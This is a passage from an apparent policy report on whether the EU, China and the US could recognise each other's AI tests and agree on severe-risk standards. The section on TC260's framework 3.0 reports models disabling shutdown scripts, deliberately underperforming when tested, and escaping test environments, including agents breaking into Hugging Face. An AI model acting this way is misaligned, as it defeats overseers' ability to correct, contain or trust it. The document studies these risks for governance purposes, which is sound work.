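The EU and the United States also now rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, but only after years of effort. European and American teams began a new round of work in May 2014, and the FDA assessed the medicines authorities of all 28 countries then in the EU. When the last assessment was complete, the news site EUbusiness reported that the arrangement for inspections was fully in place. Neither side accepts the other's decisions to approve a drug.

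According to an OECD list, the EU's recognition agreements cover three sectors with the United States (electromagnetic compatibility, telecommunications and medicines manufacturing) and about 20 with Switzerland, from toys to cable cars. Switzerland has aligned much of its product law with the EU's and uses the same European standards, so a Swiss certifier mostly checks products against rules it already knows. Chinese and US law on AI differs from EU law much more than Swiss law on toys does.

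Correia de Brito and colleagues found that governments rarely report whether their recognition agreements are in use. The number of agreements is therefore a poor measure of how much recognition takes place.

### Security products and electrical goods

The Common Criteria are a closer precedent for AI because they concern software and hardware that attackers try to break. They are an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A licensed laboratory examines the product, a national authority issues a certificate, and the other members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept that certificate. Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States started the arrangement in 1998, and about 30 countries now belong to it.

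The standard has seven assurance levels. At higher levels, the evaluator examines the design and code in more depth and attacks the product with more skill. Members originally recognised one another's certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they cut this to level 2, except for products evaluated against a "collaborative protection profile", a set of requirements and test activities that several countries have agreed on for one type of product. A firewall with a level 4 certificate from one country would count only as level 2 in another unless the evaluation followed such a profile.

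The members of the Common Criteria arrangement narrowed it largely because they wanted evaluations that different laboratories could reproduce. Deeper evaluations depend more on the evaluator's judgement, so their results are harder to compare across countries. AI safety tests have the same problem, since another laboratory can repeat a benchmark much more easily than a red-team exercise. Under the Common Criteria approach, countries would write a shared profile for, say, customer service chatbots, and recognise other evaluations only at a basic level.

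Electrical goods have a simpler scheme, the IECEE CB scheme, which the IEC runs. A manufacturer of phone chargers, for example, has one laboratory test its product against an IEC safety standard. Certifiers in other participating countries use that report when they issue their own national marks. Countries with special requirements, such as a different plug or voltage, declare them in advance so that the laboratory can test for those at the same time. Correia de Brito and colleagues counted 57 participating IEC members.

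The CB scheme works because the international standard sets both the test and most of the limits. Its reach is restricted because certifiers, not regulators, accept the reports. Correia de Brito and colleagues think it is unclear how far such schemes can replace agreements between governments. The electrical safety part of the EU-US agreement failed even though the CB scheme already existed.

An AI version could start from ISO/IEC 42119-8, the planned standard for testing generative AI. Because the drafters have left out pass marks, each country could declare its own as a national difference. The laboratory would run the test once and report the result against each mark. But the standard would also have to specify the test tightly enough for different laboratories to get the same result, and the current proposal leaves them a lot of freedom.

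### Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006

Accreditation makes a foreign certificate easier to trust because an accreditation body has examined the laboratories and certifiers behind it against international standards, mostly in the ISO/IEC 17000 series. ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 17065 covers certifiers of products. Accreditation bodies also review one another through international networks. Each EU country has a single, non-profit accreditation body, so certifiers cannot choose a more lenient one. The United States has several, which are subject to peer review.

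ISO/IEC 42006 adapts this system to AI by adding requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for certifiers that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Auditors have to understand AI as well as management systems, and the certifier has to allow enough time for the audit. If an American certifier issued the hiring company's certificate, a customer in Germany can look up who accredited that certifier and whether the accreditation covers AI management systems.

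This gives management certificates a better chance of being accepted in other countries than any other evidence about AI. But accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 confirms only that a certifier can audit how a company is run. The certifier need not be able to test a chatbot, and its auditors may never try the product.

A laboratory that tests AI systems would need accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, which covers particular test methods. An accreditation body can confirm that the laboratory follows a method correctly and has suitable staff and equipment. But if each laboratory writes its own red-teaming method, accredited laboratories may still reach different verdicts on the same chatbot. European standards bodies have begun to look at these problems. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a catalogue entry for a European technical document, lists gaps in existing schemes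 and the possible use of ISO/IEC 17065 for certifying high-risk AI.

Governments can also accept different kinds of testers for different levels of risk. China has drafted a voluntary cybersecurity label that rates internet-connected products from one to three stars, according to SESEC's *China Standardisation Newsletter* (2025). A manufacturer that wants one or two stars may use its own laboratory or an accredited outside one. For three stars, a qualified outside tester has to try to break into the product. Under a similar rule for AI, regulators would accept foreign test reports for low-risk products first and keep closer control of the rest.

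### One hiring tool in three markets

Suppose the hiring company sells one system that ranks applicants for recruiters and answers applicants' questions through a chatbot. The company has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited American certifier and a risk file based on ISO/IEC 23894. An American laboratory has also measured the gap in shortlisting rates on 2,000 past applications and red-teamed the chatbot in English. The company wants to use all four pieces of evidence in the EU, China and the United States.

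Vocabulary causes the least trouble. The company can translate the terms that differ in a one-page table, which would show, for example, that an "AI customer" in ISO/IEC 22989 is a "deployer" in the AI Act.

The certificate for the management process carries over in substance to China, because GB/T 45081 is identical to the international standard, although a Chinese buyer may still want one from a Chinese certifier. An American customer can accept the certificate by contract. In the EU, it covers much of the groundwork for EN 18286 but gives no presumption of conformity. The risk file can also be reused abroad, with additions. The EU version has to start from harm to applicants, and a Chinese assessor would want the scores that GB/T 46347 uses to grade companies.

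Test methods are harder to carry over. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists ISO/IEC 4213, an international standard for measuring the performance of systems that classify, rank or recommend, among the texts that support the European standards. If the laboratory used it, a German authority and a Chinese customer could both see how it arrived at its figures. But the company tested the tool on American applications. German CVs often describe apprenticeships, which an American model may rank badly, and Chinese CVs are in another language. The company can use the same calculation in each country, but it needs new test data.

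The red-team report is less useful abroad. Testers elsewhere can start from its list of successful attacks, but the chatbot's resistance to attacks in English is weak evidence that it would resist them in Chinese or German. China's standard for generative AI services also covers political content that the American testers probably ignored.

Countries differ in what they require for a pass, as well as in how high they set the mark. The Chinese standard sets a 90% mark for the chatbot's answers. No published European standard sets a maximum gap in shortlisting rates. In the United States, requirements vary by place. Faveri and colleagues note that New York City bars employers from using automated hiring tools that have not had an independent bias audit within the past year. The law does not set a score that the tool must reach.

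New York also differs from the EU on who may do the testing. The AI Act accepts a company's own assessment, but New York requires an independent auditor. An independent audit could count in both places, so a company that expects to sell in several countries has a reason to pay for one even where the law does not require it.

| Evidence | EU | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Useful groundwork, no presumption of conformity | Same content as GB/T 45081, but buyers may want a local certifier | Useful if the customer accepts it |
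| Risk file | Reusable after adding harm to individuals | Reusable steps, new scoring | Reusable, can be matched to NIST's framework |
| Benchmark of shortlisting rates | Method reusable, new data needed | Method reusable, new data needed | Reusable, but New York needs an independent audit |
| Red-team report on the chatbot | A starting point for tests in German | A starting point, with new tests in Chinese and for Chinese content rules | Reusable for the version tested |

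If the company spent $100,000 on each of the four items and could reuse 80% of the management work and 30% of the testing, each new market would cost it $180,000 instead of $400,000. These figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic. Once a company has set up its management system, testing makes up most of the cost of entering another market.

### Two laboratories and a 95% pass mark

Suppose now that two countries agree to pass the chatbot if at least 95% of its answers are acceptable. A laboratory in each country tests it on 2,000 prompts. One finds 1,920 acceptable answers (96%) and the other finds 1,880 (94%), so the chatbot is legal in the first country and illegal in the second.

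Chance always causes some difference, because each laboratory sees only a sample of the chatbot's possible answers. The standard error of the gap shows how large such differences usually are. With a combined pass rate of 95%, it is √(0.95 × 0.05 × (1/2,000 + 1/2,000)), or about 0.7 percentage points. The two-point gap is 2.9 times as large. If both laboratories were measuring the same thing, chance would produce a gap at least this wide in fewer than four of every 1,000 comparisons. With only 200 prompts each, chance would produce such a gap in more than a third of comparisons.

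This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. If each laboratory had used 200 questions, each worded in ten slightly different ways, its 2,000 prompts would contain much less information, and chance would be a more plausible explanation for the gap. If both laboratories had used the same 2,000 prompts, a chance difference could come only from randomness in the chatbot's answers, and a gap of two points would be even harder to attribute to chance.

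The more likely cause is a difference in method. The two results differ by 40 answers. Those answers may have begun with a warning and then revealed another applicant's details, and one laboratory may have accepted them because of the warning. Judge models made this kind of error in the AI institutes' joint tests. The chatbot would fail in both countries under the stricter rule, with about 94%, and pass in both under the more lenient one. Averaging the two results gives exactly 95%, which is a pass, but hides the disagreement.

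If the countries recognised each other's laboratories before agreeing on a scoring rule, companies would send their products to the more lenient country. The stricter country would then in effect have adopted the other's rule without deciding to. The countries therefore have to agree on the method first, including the source of the prompts, the settings, the number of attempts and the scoring of partly harmful answers.

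Even with an agreed method, companies could exploit chance. Suppose the pass mark is 95% and a chatbot's true rate is 94.5%. On 2,000 independent prompts, it has roughly a one-in-six chance of passing. If the company could pay five laboratories for separate tests and show regulators only the best result, it would have about a 60% chance of at least one pass. A recognition agreement should therefore make companies disclose every test they commission, including failures. Regulators could also require scores to exceed the mark by a set margin.

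### What recognition of frontier evaluations would need

Tests of the most capable general-purpose models look for abilities such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping someone make a biological weapon. A government that relied on another country's test would risk its own security. The existing legal routes for recognising foreign tests also do not fit well. Article 39 of the EU AI Act concerns notified bodies for high-risk systems. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, so it would decide how much weight to give a British or Japanese institute's result.

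For a safety evaluation done in one country to count in another, both governments would first have to need the same question answered. A test can measure what a model could do for a skilled attacker with its safeguards removed, or what an ordinary user could get from the public version. UK AISI reports that France's institute advises evaluators to begin by identifying the decision their work will inform. A result that helps one government decide whether to warn its banks about cyberattacks may not help another decide whether to allow a model's release.

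An institute can confirm a foreign result only if it can test the same model, and for most frontier models that depends on what access the developer grants. One institute may get a version without safeguards while another gets only the public product, so their results would describe different systems. A recognition agreement would need a standard level of access for all participating institutes, a fixed identifier for each model version, and a rule on how large an update has to be before the earlier result expires.

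A full report on a dangerous capability may contain instructions for misuse or a company's trade secrets. The EU-US agreement protected trade secrets by barring both sides and their laboratories from publishing what they exchanged. For AI, the Canadian institute advises withholding sensitive details, including successful ways around a model's safeguards. This is sensible, but the receiving government is then less able to check the result and has to trust the institute that did the work. The FDA built such trust by assessing each European authority. Institutes could build it by observing one another's tests and letting cleared staff read the full reports on site.

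If test questions become public, a developer may train on them, even by accident, and the score becomes much less informative. Suppose a model can solve half of a 1,000-question test of hacking skills. If it has memorised the answers to 100 of the questions, it will solve those and half of the remaining 900, for a score of 55%. Leakage makes a model look more capable than it is on a test like this, and can make it look safer on a test of its refusals. Institutes therefore have good reason to keep their questions private, but this also prevents others from repeating the test.

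Institutes could keep their own questions private and still compare results by regularly testing the same few reference models. If one institute scored every reference model five points higher than the others did, the group would know that that institute's questions were easier and could adjust for the difference. Testing laboratories in other fields already compare their results by measuring identical samples. An institute could also share a small set of questions with its partners under strict security and replace them after each round. Reference models would have to stay available and unchanged for years, which is easiest with models whose weights anyone can download.

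An agreement on frontier AI would also need to let each side act at once against a dangerous product and contest a laboratory's competence, as the 1998 agreement did. Its deadline for warning partners would need to be shorter than the 15 days allowed in 1998. Recognising institutes would be more practical than negotiating over each result, since developers release models faster than governments could agree on them one at a time.

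Governments have so far signed agreements to work together on tests, which are much weaker than agreements to accept each other's results. Under a memorandum of April 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes planned to develop tests together and run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model. As announced, the memorandum did not cover the acceptance of results. The network of AI institutes shares methods voluntarily, and the working group between China and Russia is still at the study stage.

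Faveri and colleagues propose a five-year roadmap for governments on AI rules in general, with trust and verification systems in months 24 to 48 and cross-border integration in months 36 to 60. A government that started when they published it, in November 2025, would be in the cross-border stage from late 2028 to late 2030.

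## Can countries agree on severe risks while their standards differ?

Faveri and colleagues' roadmap covers AI rules of every kind, but governments may be able to move faster on a few harms that none of them wants, such as a biological weapon made with AI, a large cyberattack by AI, or an AI system that people can no longer control. These harms cross borders more easily than the effects of a biased hiring tool. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who argues that a biological weapon developed by a non-state group with AI could be catastrophic for both China and the United States.

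Differing standards are a bigger obstacle to some agreements than to others. Governments can promise to keep humans in control of AI without defining anything. They can promise to warn each other about accidents if they have a rough shared idea of what an accident is. But if they want to ban models above a certain level of danger, they have to measure danger the same way, which brings back the problems with test methods and pass marks.

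### China's yearly framework

TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Its treatment of loss of control has become more concrete. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces the first two versions. In 2024 TC260 wrote that it could not rule out future AI obtaining resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. In 2025 it added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and it made preventing loss of control a principle of governance.

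TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, describes some dangerous behaviour that has already occurred. Models have disabled the script meant to shut them down, deliberately done worse when they noticed a test, and broken out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. The framework refers to industry reports and names no models, but similar cases are public. In July 2026 escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and in August Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. The United States and China therefore both have recent examples from their own companies.

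Version 2.0 gave more space to weapons than the first version, as Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. TC260 warned that terrorists might learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from AI systems that retrieve documents. It recommended keeping sensitive data on these subjects out of training sets. To address loss of control, it suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

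The framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. But regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies, according to Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a Chinese news report on version 3.0. TC260 also tends to turn its frameworks into standards. It took four months to draft a plan of standards for implementing the first version, and ten days after releasing version 2.0 it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

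That does not mean standards on the gravest harms are close. *AI Safety in China #26*, from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, lists the priorities that TC260 published in April 2026. They include agent safety, guardrails and risk grading, but no standard specifically on weapons or cyberattacks. Sheehan and Singer note that control of political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and they expect it to remain prominent.

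### The European code of practice

The EU has gone furthest in attaching duties to severe risks. Its code of practice for general-purpose models includes the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to meet compulsory duties under the AI Act. The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

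Signatories have to assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its own model has not yet reached.

Suppose the developer whose language model runs inside the hiring tool sets two tiers for cyber offence. A model reaches the lower tier if it can find known flaws in small programs, and the higher tier if it can break into a well-defended company network with little help. The developer's current model is in the lower tier. The developer has to estimate when one of its models will reach the higher tier and describe the protections that model would need. It must also leave a safety margin, because its testers may not have found everything the model can do. It might therefore treat a model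 as having reached the higher tier once it can complete most of the steps of such a break-in.

If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead. It has to hold back or restrict the model, add protections and repeat the assessment. Before the model goes on the market, the company has to send a report to the Commission's AI Office. After release, independent evaluators get free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

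The weakness of the EU's system is that companies have a common duty to stop, but each decides at what point it must do so. A rival could put the higher tier at attacks on a national power grid, which would let it release a more dangerous model under the same code. Each company must justify its choice to the AI Office, which may push companies towards similar tiers over time.

### The American project

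The closest American counterpart is a standard in preparation, INCITS 594202x. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people to join the project in June. INCITS, an ANSI-accredited committee that develops information technology standards, wants a framework for managing the risks unique to frontier AI, from identifying them to treating them. The announcement mentions cyber and biological threats but does not name loss of control.

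The Frontier Model Forum supports the project, and its director, Chris Meserole, moderated a July 2026 session on it with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. A finished text would be voluntary, and the United States could offer it to SC 42 as the starting point for an international standard. That would give American developers the same kind of head start as NIST's zero drafts.

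### Shared categories and separate thresholds

| | China (TC260's frameworks) | EU (code of practice) | United States (INCITS 594202x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological |
| Cyberattacks | Wider access to attack tools, and attacks that agents start themselves | Cyber offence | Cyber threats |
| Loss of human control | Covered since 2024 | Covered | Not named in the announcement |
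| Thresholds | Grades based on use, level of intelligence and scale | Measurable tiers that each company sets | In preparation |
| Testing | Companies' own checks, outside verification and spot checks by regulators | Companies' own evaluations, with access for outside evaluators | In preparation |
| Duty to hold back a dangerous model | Recommended measures only | Yes, for signatories | In preparation |

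The three projects agree most closely on the categories of harm, but "loss of control" needs careful translation because TC260 uses the term for an AI system that escapes human oversight, for an agent that misbehaves, and for weapons knowledge that spreads too widely. A European and a Chinese official could agree to "prevent loss of control" and later find that they meant different things.

Chinese grades and European tiers also measure different things. TC260 grades an application by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how many people it reaches. A widely used medical chatbot could therefore rank above a powerful hacking model with a hundred users. The European tiers start from what the model can do, regardless of how many people use it. The Chinese approach makes sense for ordinary products, but a single user may be enough to cause severe harm with a model that can be used as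 a weapon.

In the 央广网 news report *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the Chinese cyberspace regulator's technical support centre said that China urgently needs regular professional tests to detect poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails.

### Developers' frameworks and risk management standards

Some developers already use categories like those in the European code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, and another developer's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) both cover the code's four risks. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from the outcomes the company wants to prevent and covers three kinds of catastrophe: cyber, chemical and biological, and loss of control.

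*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) presents traditional risk management as a useful way to identify, analyse and reduce safety risks. ISO/IEC 23894, China's GB/T 46347 and the European code all follow this sequence. The code also bars a company from proceeding when the risk is unacceptable, whereas ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance and leaves that decision to the company. A Chinese and a European developer could therefore keep similar records of their risk work and still make opposite decisions about a release.

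AI companies do not always connect their risk thresholds to specific protections. In *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared developers' protections with their published thresholds. It found that the framework covering the Grok models described protections such as safety training and filters only in general terms, and that these did not correspond to the company's threshold, so a reader could not tell what the company would do when a model reached it. The institute found no public safety framework for three other companies. A formal standard would help even without common thresholds, because an auditor could check whether each threshold leads to a particular action.

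### Chinese tests of frontier risks

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, runs a state-backed benchmark for AI safety. In February 2026 it added tests for "frontier safety", covering deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. These topics are close to what the European code requires, but the published results have been much narrower. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, notes that the results for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination. Concordia AI reports that the first results of 2026 dealt with agents on phones and other devices, which produced little harmful text but in many cases had trouble refusing malicious tasks.

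CAICT also publishes its results without naming the models. That may encourage Chinese companies to take part, but it makes the results nearly useless to a foreign government that wants to know whether a particular model can help with a cyberattack. The testing categories CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks, and Concordia AI found it unclear when CAICT would test for the rest.

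Concordia AI has its own monitoring platform. According to headlines in its *AI Safety in China*, the platform's report for early 2026 found that protections against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. The August results suggest that Chinese testers can rate severe risks on a scale, but the government does not have to act on those ratings.

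It is also unclear which Chinese body foreign institutes should deal with. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a summit in France in February 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. CnAISDA has not joined those institutes' network. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the newsletter Geopolitechs expected a new international organisation to replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety. Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's AI safety group, has called for exploring mutual recognition of evaluation results. This is the most direct Chinese offer on testing so far, but it came from the head of a drafting group, not from a ministry.

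### Three groupings for frontier standards

Before most of these bodies existed, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposed three groups of countries that could write safety standards for frontier AI. It rated them on responsiveness (how fast they could write and revise standards), legitimacy (how widely others would accept the result) and technical expertise.

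| Grouping | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded states that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, possibly with those states | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Methods for understanding how models work inside |

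The paper envisaged using all three at once, with the safety institutes taking part in each to keep them consistent. Like-minded states could agree on a threshold quickly and then submit it to SC 42. SC 42 scored low on expertise because national standards bodies are generalists that collect the views of their own industries. The institutes could make up for this by advising the national bodies.

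Like-minded states have moved quickly on how to run tests but not on thresholds. The network of government institutes published guidance on automated capability tests in July 2026, but it sets no limits on what a model may be able to do. The European code imposes a duty to stop, but only for the EU, and each company sets its own tiers.

Politics has also divided the group. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) describes a declaration of 9 November that six countries and ten companies signed, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits. The United States, Google and Meta did not sign. The 2024 paper predicted that a small group of friendly states would find it easier to agree on thresholds, but so far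 they have had trouble getting everyone to sign even general promises.

Washington has instead reached a voluntary agreement with companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards resemble the European code, a company such as OpenAI could use the same evidence for both. Otherwise, the largest developers will have to work with different rules from allied governments for the same models.

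**The United States and China.** Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments launched talks on AI in May 2026 and had held their first dialogue by late September. When Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither side agreed to slow anything down. Before the talks, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

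The incident channel is close to what the 2024 paper described as achievable for this pair, though it came later than hoped and governments did not set it up through their safety institutes. Whether it becomes a working arrangement depends partly on who takes part. In Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), an analyst named Hart says that China often sent foreign ministry officials without technical expertise to talks under the Biden administration, and used the meetings mainly to gather information. Hart will judge the new dialogue by whether Chinese technical experts attend.

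The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks.

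**A worldwide group.** SC 42 has yet to publish a standard for frontier risks, which is consistent with the paper's low rating for speed. Two other forums now compete for the same role. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Days later, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries agreed to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to China Economic Net's *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (2026). Xi had proposed WAICO to promote cooperation on technical standards, among other things, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

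Neither forum has the universal acceptance that the paper hoped a large membership would bring. The United States called the UN's scientific panel on AI an overreach and declared that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate". WAICO began with fewer than half as many countries as SC 42 has members. SC 42 is slow, but the United States and China both vote there and neither controls it. That fits China's stated wish for an equal part in setting AI standards, described in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026).

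### How separate forums could harden the split

Forums that start with vague promises eventually write definitions, which governments and companies then build on. Suppose WAICO adopted TC260's way of grading risks and several of its members wrote it into their laws, while American auditors worked from the White House's minimum controls and European ones from the code. After a few years, each group would have trained inspectors, certified companies and signed contracts using its own terms. Replacing those terms with a common text would be much harder than agreeing on one now, even if everyone thought the common text was better.

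Some differences go beyond wording. In version 3.0 of its framework, TC260 lists "unilateral coercive measures" such as export controls among AI safety risks, because they could cut China off from chips and software. US officials see the same controls as a way to protect national security. A joint list of AI risks would have to leave this item out, and Chinese negotiators may want something in return.

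Open models cause a more practical problem. Chinese developers release many of their strongest models for anyone to download, and TC260 itself warns that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that nobody can fix every copy. Under the European code, a company does not need to protect a model against theft if a more capable one is already available to download. A Chinese decision to release a very strong model could therefore reduce the security that European rules require of weaker closed models. The exemption is reasonable, since a thief gains little by stealing an inferior model. But it makes a country's rules on severe risks depend partly on what other countries allow, and an agreement that left out open models would leave a large gap.

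Each side also tends to see the other as the source of the danger. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. When leading American developers called for slower AI development that month, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as fearmongering. If a government believes a safety proposal is meant to hold it back, it will prefer a forum where it has more influence.

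There is little evidence that separate forums have already caused this damage, because most are less than a year old. Membership also overlaps. Singapore belongs to the network of AI institutes and helps lead SC 42's work on testing, and The Straits Times reported in September that Singapore was considering an invitation to join a China-led AI bloc, presumably WAICO. A country in both the network and the bloc could introduce definitions from one into the other.

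### What a narrow agreement would need

In 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could agree without a common definition of AI, test or technical standard because the promise concerned what governments do with their own weapons, so neither had to assess the other's products. But neither side can check whether the other is keeping the promise, and Hürriyet Daily News reports that little has followed.

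An incident channel is a better next step because each warning has some immediate use. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a laboratory in Shanghai and starts breaking into servers in California. The Chinese side would need to send only a few facts:

- when the agent escaped and which systems it has attacked;
- which model it runs on and what tools it can use;
- how to recognise its traffic and how to stop it;
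- whom to call.

The Americans could act on this message whether or not they accepted Chinese test methods, but the two sides would still have to agree on when to send one. They could start with a short list of events that everyone would recognise, such as an AI system getting into an outside computer without permission or copying itself to one. Cases like the break-in at Hugging Face would clearly qualify. Near misses inside a laboratory would be harder to include, because reporting them could reveal how advanced a company's work is.

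Scientists have also agreed on research priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers the assessment of loss-of-control risk, and its contributors come from CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Alibaba as well as Anthropic and Oxford. Their agreement does not bind any government, but officials in China and the West can consult contributors who already know one another.

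A narrow agreement would run into the differences between standards when it set a shared limit on dangerous capabilities. Suppose two countries agreed to hold back any model that succeeds at more than 20% of a set of serious hacking tasks, and a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt at each task. The agreement as written would allow a laboratory to average all attempts, report 10% and release the model. It would also allow a laboratory to give the model ten independent attempts at each task, count a task as solved after one success, and report about 65%, because the chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

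Governments could prepare for such a limit before they commit to one. An American and a Chinese institute could each run the same hacking tasks on an open model such as GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, and compare their scores and records. Neither would need a developer's permission or have to reveal what its own country's closed models can do. They could use only tasks that both sides already consider public, so the exercise would reveal little about the most dangerous abilities. It would require the Chinese technical experts whom Hart wants included in talks, and American experts with permission to work with them.
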